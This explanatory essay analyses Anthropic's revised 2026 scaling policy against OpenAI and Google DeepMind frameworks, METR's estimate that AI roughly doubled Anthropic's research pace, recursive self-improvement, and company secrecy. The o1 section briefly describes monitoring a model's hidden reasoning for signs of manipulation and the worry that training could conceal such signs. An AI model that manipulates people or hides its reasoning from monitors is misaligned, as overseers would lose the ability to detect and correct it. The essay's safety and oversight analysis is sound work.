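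News reports tended to describe the exemption as narrower than it is. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. Under the July text, the duty to delay lapses even if no competitor has released such a model, provided Anthropic lacks clear evidence that nobody else will soon develop one. Companies that hide their best work from one another will rarely have that evidence.

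The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to go ahead quietly. If the company thinks the risk across the industry is high and justifies its own work partly by what other developers are doing, its report must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board must approve the report, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard the company's public mission against shareholders' interests.

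### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other leading developers have similar thresholds. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company revised in February and September 2025.

| | Trigger | Duty | If a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Logging, security research, alignment tests, reviewed reports; delay only as the appendix requires | The duty to delay ends when the significant lead does |
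| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security controls | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on conditions |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could automate any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Stronger security, and a case for safety before release or large-scale internal use | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |

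OpenAI's duty to halt is the strictest in the table, but it applies very late. A company whose rate of progress had tripled because of AI would be far past Anthropic's threshold but still well short of the fivefold speed that OpenAI treats as critical, unless it also had a superhuman AI researcher. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to Anthropic's. Its February 2025 version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration. Google DeepMind's requirement of a safety case for large-scale internal use is sensible, since a company can speed up its own research without releasing anything.

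OpenAI sets more conditions than the others on relaxing its rules. It may relax them if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. But it must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

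A single careless developer could trigger all these clauses. Its conduct might allow OpenAI to lower its requirements and give Google DeepMind a reason not to adopt some of its own requirements. It might also release Anthropic from any duty to match its competitors' safeguards, because that duty applies only when all those competitors are careful.

### The argument over pausing alone

A hypothetical timeline illustrates Anthropic's case for the lead condition. Suppose Anthropic could reach a dangerous capability in 4 years and a less careful competitor could reach it in 4.5, but the safeguards need 5. If Anthropic stops at 4 years and waits for the safeguards, the competitor still reaches the capability at 4.5 years, without protection. The first six months of the pause delay the danger by six months, but the next six add no delay and leave the less careful company alone at the frontier.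 A developer that pauses only while it has a lead gets the same delay without leaving the frontier to its competitor.

This reasoning treats the competitor's date as fixed, but Anthropic's chief executive has acknowledged that being ahead "also accelerates the field" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If followers copy the leader's methods and use its results to raise money, a pause by the leader slows them too, and the competitor in the example might need 4.8 years instead of 4.5. The argument for stopping alone gets stronger as this effect grows. Amodei nevertheless considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

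Critics object that Anthropic's duty to delay now lapses in a close race, when a commitment to pause would make the most difference. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing and might do so without any promise. In a close race it loses much more, and race models predict the worst safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and had made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another in future agreements. He credited the company with admitting the change in advance. In a companion post, he called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can rewrite it at any time and its central terms, such as "strong argument", leave the judgment to the company.

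Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had advocated the change, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in his own name. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself in advance. One commenter on the post, who had got that impression from Anthropic employees, recalled that in almost every conversation they had contrasted the policy with any vague promises about not pushing the frontier, and had told him to hold Anthropic to the policy as an explicit commitment.

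Karnofsky is probably right about the text, and the commenter is probably right about how people understood it. Job applicants and legislators could not tell from a clause permitting revision how likely a revision was, and if employees described the policy as firm, their listeners had good reason to discount the clause. The 2023 promise resembled what Imbrie, Daniels and Toner call "tying hands", so it could reassure outsiders only as long as they believed that Anthropic would rather pause than face the embarrassment of breaking its promise.

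Anthropic's conditional commitment to match careful competitors still has some use when each developer would hold back if it knew the others would, because a company can keep such a promise without falling behind. But the promise works only if companies can verify each other's safeguards. Anthropic requires strong evidence of its competitors' safeguards, and acknowledged in the appendix that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which scenario applies. Without inspectors whom all the companies trust, each company can keep delaying its own restraint while it waits for proof about the others.

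### Changes since July 2026

Zinner found that as of 12 November, two days after Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, the latest dated entry on its policy page was still the August risk report. In the filing, Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications", without stating which future models it had in mind or when it expected them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it will "imminently" have a highly capable model, as the duty to delay requires, or whether it believes it has a significant lead. In a post that ETV Bharat carried, McCandlish had promised a report on where Anthropic stood against the policy and new steps on safety and security.

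On 30 November, Anthropic said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, and older models can continue the research in the meantime. But the wait is aimed at the speed of development, unlike the safeguards that the policy attaches to the threshold. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its safeguards, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

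The postponement is some evidence for Karnofsky's side, since the company held back a model without citing a clause that required it to. But Amodei described these actions as voluntary first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Until the company writes them into the policy, it can shorten or abandon the wait without amending the policy.

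## METR's measurement of AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic, 2026

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration depends on a rate of progress that outsiders could hardly measure, because the newest models and the records of how staff built them were inside the company. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic let METR try to measure it from inside. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

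### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's work at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews. The blogger Zvi reproduced the list of data METR could use in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It includes test scores for internal models, training compute, headcount, past efficiency gains, spending on AI agents and internal surveys of how much AI helped each team. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

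KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without this conflict of interest review that person's work.

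METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The material Anthropic removed from the full report of about 100 pages included the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still disclose where its conclusions depended on missing material, and it conceded that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

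METR was also going to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability research and safety research, but Anthropic withdrew this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, Bot Mutiny reported. METR ended up measuring only work on capabilities, but the danger in the worked example of the unprotected gap depended on whether work on safeguards sped up along with it.

### From test scores to a rate of progress

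No single test can track several years of AI progress, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index assigns each test a difficulty and each model an ability, using the values that best explain which models scored well on which tests. AECI is Anthropic's version of the index.

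METR plotted the AECI scores of Anthropic's models against time and compared the slope before October 2025 with the slope afterwards. If the scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the speed-up would be 19 ÷ 10, or 1.9, and Anthropic would have made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the day on which each became available to most employees.

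| | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The index has no natural unit, so this assumption affects how much progress each point represents. In the invented example, the speed-up is 1.9 only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. If it represents only 0.6 times as much, the 19 points are equivalent to 11.4 points lower on the scale, and the speed-up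 is 1.1. Anthropic's models also now score close to full marks on many of the tests, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first explanation is right, the true speed-up is probably nearer 1.4 than 1.9.

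The index also covers only tasks that a program or another model can grade. METR warned that this could exaggerate the improvement, because progress may be slower on messy work with no clear answer. It also said the true speed-up might be higher, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI has at times grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world.

METR based its overall judgment on the redacted evidence as well as the index. Most of the people who worked on the assessment, though not all, concluded that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. They had expected otherwise, since a marked acceleration would normally require a large increase in some input to research. Readers who trust METR can reasonably take 2 as the best single estimate of the speed-up, but from the public evidence alone they can be fairly confident only that Anthropic sped up, not that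 it doubled its pace.

### How much of it was AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic had been using more compute every year, but that steady growth had already contributed to the earlier rate of progress. Compute would have had to grow faster than before to accelerate progress, and METR concluded that it had not, based on internal company figures that the public version omits.

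Causes other than AI are harder to exclude. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent. It called this a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

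AI mostly helped researchers rather than replacing them. One researcher recalled that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and said that with AI they tried far more. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

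Anthropic's own figures for 2026 need not conflict with this. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May. In September it added that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did that work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each task. This share also gives routine tasks as much weight as the few that determine how good the next model is, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work without yet being able to do any of the most important parts alone.

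### Why a twelvefold gain counts for little

Anthropic employees estimated in October that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated it as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

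METR had criticised Anthropic's use of surveys before. The company's risk report of February 2026 argued, citing a staff survey, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In its review, METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, a kind of acceleration that METR went on to find in the autumn.

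Controlled experiments would be better than polls, but they have become difficult to run. METR (2026) tried to measure how much faster software developers worked with AI and found that many refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. Those developers probably gained the most, so their absence made the measured gain too small. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task. METR thought developers were gaining more than in early 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more.

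Another approach starts from the quantity of code. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from this figure that if a line of code is as useful as it used to be, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. In such a model, if coding contributes a third of research output and nothing else changes, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and code written by AI may be wordier than code written by people.

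### Cotra's calculation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calculates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Her answer, which she reaches in three steps, is "maybe" 10 times, close to the staff's own estimate.

She begins by separating the two sources of progress. A model's capability depends on training compute and on algorithms, and researchers can improve only the algorithms. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, a year's gain rises from ninefold to 81-fold. Compute still only triples, so algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress. More generally, if algorithms used to supply a share *s* of progress, then

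algorithmic speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1)/*s*

Doubling the pace requires algorithms to improve 3 times as fast if *s* is one half, and 2.5 times as fast if *s* is two thirds. Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' labour and the computing power they need to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combines them with a Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use for two inputs. The pace of algorithmic progress is then the square root of labour times the square root of computing power for experiments. If that computing power follows its previous trend, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Algorithms that improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore require 4 to 9 times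 the labour.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and Anthropic cannot hire people fast enough to compensate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. She thinks the required uplift may be about 10x after several months, though she calls the number very uncertain. She compares this to researchers working in a bubble where they experience ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since large teams lose time to coordination.

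### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The table applies Cotra's first two steps to METR's plausible range, assuming algorithms supplied half of earlier progress. The last three columns show how much research labour Anthropic would need, compared with its earlier trend.

| Overall speed-up | Algorithmic speed-up | Labour counts for two thirds | Labour and experiments count equally | Labour counts for one third |
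|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 125 |

The requirement depends heavily on both assumptions. At a speed-up of 2, reducing the weight of labour from two thirds to one third raises the requirement from about 5 to 27. With equal weights, METR's uncertainty about the speed-up alone puts the requirement anywhere from 2.6 to 25. Kwa's estimate of more than 2 is consistent with nearly every figure in the table, so it does little to narrow the range.

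The formula also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If the two are harder to substitute, more labour may speed up research only so much. Suppose research output is instead the harmonic mean of labour and experiments, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. Ten times the labour then raises output only 1.8 times, and even unlimited labour cannot more than double it, so labour alone could never make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR's estimate is right, either experiments constrain researchers less than this formula implies or something besides labour also helped.

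One candidate is more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is a separate use of the chips. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as its earlier trend would have provided, doubling the pace under equal weights would require 4.5 times the labour instead of 9. AI might have a similar effect by helping researchers choose experiments better or waste less computing power on them.

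The similarity between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 adds little support, because one figure rests on adjustable assumptions and the other on an emoji poll. Her more general point still holds. If AI speeds up progress only through researchers' labour, and labour is one of several inputs, then AI must speed up that labour by more than it speeds up overall progress. A modest overall speed-up can therefore accompany a large change in how researchers work.

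### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn but lagged behind what the company knew. In the public version of its August risk report, it said AI had sped up work considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL quoted METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

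Though small for most purposes, this error matters because Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2. Readers of the public report would have concluded that the company was below the threshold, when the private report indicated that it was at the threshold. METR thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning, but it agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

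Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave the speed-up as at least 1.5, according to Zvi. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave it as 1.7, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November it had concluded that it did meet the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

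Cotra had argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the line. The case is strong if progress is compared with the company's past, since METR's best estimate is that the pace has doubled. But under the July policy, progress must also be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and METR's central figures fall short of that. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI then multiplies it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80 per cent share, the overall pace would have to reach nearly 2.7 times the old one for it to be twice what it would be without AI.

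METR would not find a speed-up of 2.7 surprising, and the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as what it observes. If AI had already raised the pace somewhat before October 2025, the true effect is also larger than this calculation suggests. The evidence therefore better supports Anthropic's conclusion, that it met the threshold based on what it expects, than Cotra's view, that it had actually crossed the threshold. Anthropic's own analysis, which McCandlish promised after METR's report, would be most useful if it included an estimate of the pace without AI.

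### The sceptics and the public record

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that the public cannot use. From the released models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Zvi always doubted this reading but accepts that it was valid until METR added the internal models. The technology writer Ramez Naam made a sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) and read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

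A single jump in scores and a lasting acceleration look alike at first, because one exceptional model with few successors makes the trend line steeper in either case. Only later scores can distinguish them, since scores return to the old slope after a jump but stay on the new one after an acceleration. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three more models, which METR's report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their scores made a lasting acceleration look more likely, but three models over a few months are a short record, and outsiders cannot test any of them.

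Progress can also speed up because developers adopt a better method. Epoch AI examined four measures of public models' abilities and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of them. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-off improvement and then a trend 2 to 3 times as steep as that of other models. So the field can more than double its pace on some measures without AI doing the research. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before developers released reasoning models, so some of the difference it found between earlier and recent progress may come from the change of method. This would fit METR's suspicion that Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow.

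The sceptics' evidence is weakest against METR's claim about the present. METR looked at internal models, interviewed the people who built them, and judged that AI accounted for most of the acceleration in October. Public models show what a developer could do some months ago. If a company keeps its best systems for its own research, outsiders will see the acceleration late or not at all.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

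A doubled pace of progress is serious but manageable if it holds steady. The greater fear is that faster progress will produce AI systems that are better at research, which will speed up progress again. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

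In the METR note *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper on whether such feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration. That depends on which of two effects is stronger. Each improvement in algorithms makes AI a better researcher, but it also uses up an idea and leaves harder ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how a small shortfall in AI's contribution to research can make progress slow down rather than speed up. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before, that the computing power for experiments stays fixed, and that labour and experiments count equally. AI then has to multiply research labour by 4 with each doubling to keep the pace steady, because quadrupling labour alone only doubles research effort. If it multiplies labour by 3, each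 doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and the acceleration fades. If it multiplies labour by 8, each doubling takes about 30 per cent less time. Starting from a first doubling of six months, an endless series of doublings would then fit into less than two years. No real process could do that, so the model must break down at some point, but possibly only after a great deal of progress.

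METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current view. The most important numbers are how quickly ideas become harder to find and how much each new model adds to researchers' output. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress are relevant to both, but outsiders cannot check them because the company redacted them.

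## Keeping research secret so as not to speed up rivals

According to METR, Anthropic explained that it had redacted the November report so that confidential details would not speed up its competitors' work. OpenAI had cited safety as well as competition when it left most technical details out of its GPT-4 report in March 2023. That same month, Anthropic announced that it would generally not publish its capabilities research. Such secrecy can slow the field only if competitors can't easily work out the same things themselves.

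### How much a competitor needs to know

A competitor can learn from a published method, from leaked details, or just from knowing that something works. Suppose a research team has ten promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them one at a time, the team finds the right one after 5.5 months on average. A leak that rules out five of the ideas cuts the average to 3 months, and a published method cuts it to the one month needed to reproduce the result. Knowing only that one of the ideas works leaves the average at 5.5 months, but it makes the team less likely to give up. A research director who would have stopped after three failures, and so had a 30 per cent chance of success, now has a reason to continue.

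A competitor rich enough to test all ten ideas at once has the answer in a month without a leak or a published paper. Secrecy about methods therefore holds back a small laboratory for longer than a large one, and announcing a result can speed up frontier development even if the developer doesn't explain how it got the result.

### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and refined using human feedback. It withheld the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of training compute, how it built the dataset, and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" but did not specify those implications. It may have feared a faster race, or people building a dangerous model of their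 own. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge shortly after the launch that competition was a more important reason than safety at the time, though he expected that to change.

Outsiders soon began to estimate what OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4. OpenAI had published a chart of how performance improved with compute, but hid the absolute amounts by setting GPT-4's compute at 1. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used the chart to estimate the model's size. According to published scaling laws, an ordinary model of the size the chart implied would have needed about 60 times as much text as was available for GPT-3. The paper therefore considered a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, and estimated roughly 1.1 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training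 adjusts). In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it presented as inside details, including a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI confirmed neither figure, so the agreement about the design is weak evidence at best.

The report also contained encouraging news for competitors. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from much smaller models, using the formula

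*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *c* is the error that remains no matter how much compute a developer uses. The other constants describe how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately. Nobody could rebuild GPT-4 from this formula, and earlier papers had reported similar regularities. But competitors could learn from the result that cheap experiments can predict how well a very expensive training run will go, which made joining the race less risky.

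### Anthropic's rule on publishing

Anthropic's secrecy policy applies only to research that makes models better at any kind of task. *Core views on AI safety* distinguishes this from research on training models to be helpful and honest, and from research on checking whether they are. Anthropic justified the policy by the danger of faster progress and gave no commercial reason, though the policy also protects its products.

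Some research falls on both sides of this line. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on this method, which later helped make ChatGPT successful. A company with Anthropic's policy could have published that work in good faith and still sped up the field.

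Keeping research secret also does little to stop a lab's results from spurring rivals. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus's benchmark scores, competitors didn't need a paper to learn what they had to beat.

### The redactions of November 2026

Anthropic kept evidence for a claim about danger out of METR's report. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Infobae reported that METR acknowledged the report is not transparent about the evidence.

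McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, defended the decision in the post that ETV Bharat carried. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping others go faster would worsen the risks that concern METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said it was still assessing the pros and cons. Brinsa points out that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

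McCandlish's argument has merit, since several companies moving at double speed would be more dangerous than one. But competitors can already learn from METR's public conclusions that AI can probably help a leading developer double its pace. The redactions may delay competitors considerably if Anthropic's speed-up came from an unusual technique, but they protect very little if it came mostly from using AI agents more widely, which every frontier developer can do. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case without the evidence Anthropic removed.

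### How long o1 stayed ahead

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, provides a rough test of whether secrecy delays imitation. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 without disclosing the model's size, training data or the details of its training method. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the full reasoning for signs of manipulation. Monitoring is a safety reason unrelated to slowing competitors. OpenAI did not want to train the model to make its reasoning presentable, because that could hide those signs, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text.

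OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It also reported that performance kept improving with more training and more time to reason. These disclosures gave competitors a rough idea of what to try.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI's preview of o1, and the finished model, R1, after 130 days, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2 per cent for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December.

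DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published a paper on how it had trained the model, though not the training data. The central method is simple. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the attempts that did better than the group's average more likely. An attempt with reward *r* gets the score

(*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

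If two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempts then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, measured in standard deviations from the average. DeepSeek trained an experimental version with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

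Within days of the R1 paper, Berkeley researcher Jiayi Pan and his colleagues reported reproducing the basic effect with a small model on a number puzzle for less than $30. DeepSeek also taught smaller models to reason by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions generated during the R1 project. This suggests that OpenAI protected something valuable by hiding o1's reasoning, because competitors could have trained their models on it.

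However, DeepSeek may have started before o1 came out, so the 130 days between the two releases may understate how long it took. It had published the scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1's release. Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the codename Strawberry. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a comparable model on the same day as R1, so several laboratories may already have been close to the idea.

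OpenAI later told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its underlying model contained some AI-generated text.

In this case, secrecy did not keep a capable competitor more than about four months behind. Nobody knows how much of that delay was due to secrecy, because that depends on how soon DeepSeek would have matched o1 if OpenAI had published everything or announced nothing.

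### What outsiders lose

Secrecy about methods also prevents outsiders from checking a company's claims about danger. METR's (2026) criticism of Anthropic's February risk report showed the value of such checks. The risk report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Readers can at least see where a report has been redacted, but they may not notice that evidence has been omitted.

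Even experts can misjudge the pace of progress from public evidence. Zvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Legislators who rely on public evidence are likely to prepare too slowly.

Secrecy can therefore increase the danger it is supposed to reduce. In the worked example of the unprotected gap, suppose that secrecy delays a dangerous capability by three months but delays legislators in finishing the necessary rules by six. If those rules are the last safeguard to be ready, the gap grows by three months.

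### Giving access without publishing everything

One remedy is to let independent evaluators see what the public cannot. In October 2026, as part of its promise to embed evaluators, Anthropic gave METR access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. The November report came from a separate review, so its heavy redactions do not show how well this arrangement works.

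Even this access excludes model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, that commercial secrets can also matter to an assessment of risk. The companies also choose their evaluators and give weaker rights to those they trust less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

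Evaluators can also study several companies together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public one, but had no editorial control. A joint report could disclose a worrying finding without identifying the company it came from, which might make companies less reluctant to share it.

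Disclosing research to governments informs people who can act on it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argued in May 2025 that if a company learns its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials must hear of it immediately. Companies could report measurements of acceleration in the same way. But a government that learned how one company had doubled its pace might use that knowledge to speed up a national programme, so companies should tell officials the rate of acceleration and the risks before they disclose the method.

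Delayed publication avoids some of these problems. If a competitor would discover a method on its own in six months, publishing it after four months saves the competitor at most two months, and publishing it after six saves no time. Once the research is published, outsiders can also check what the company claimed while it was secret. But delayed publication gives poor warning when progress is fast, because if the pace doubles, the field advances as much in six months as it used to in a year.

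### Telling the motives apart

A company that keeps secrets mainly to prevent acceleration should withhold its methods but publish how fast it is moving and how its safety tests went, since these help competitors much less. Anthropic's August risk report fell short of this standard because the public version left out the company's doubt about whether the speed-up was still below a factor of 2. Publishing that doubt would not have revealed any methods. Google and OpenAI, which Transformer criticised, did no better. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Haste could explain both decisions, but fear of helping competitors would not be a good reason to withhold safety results.

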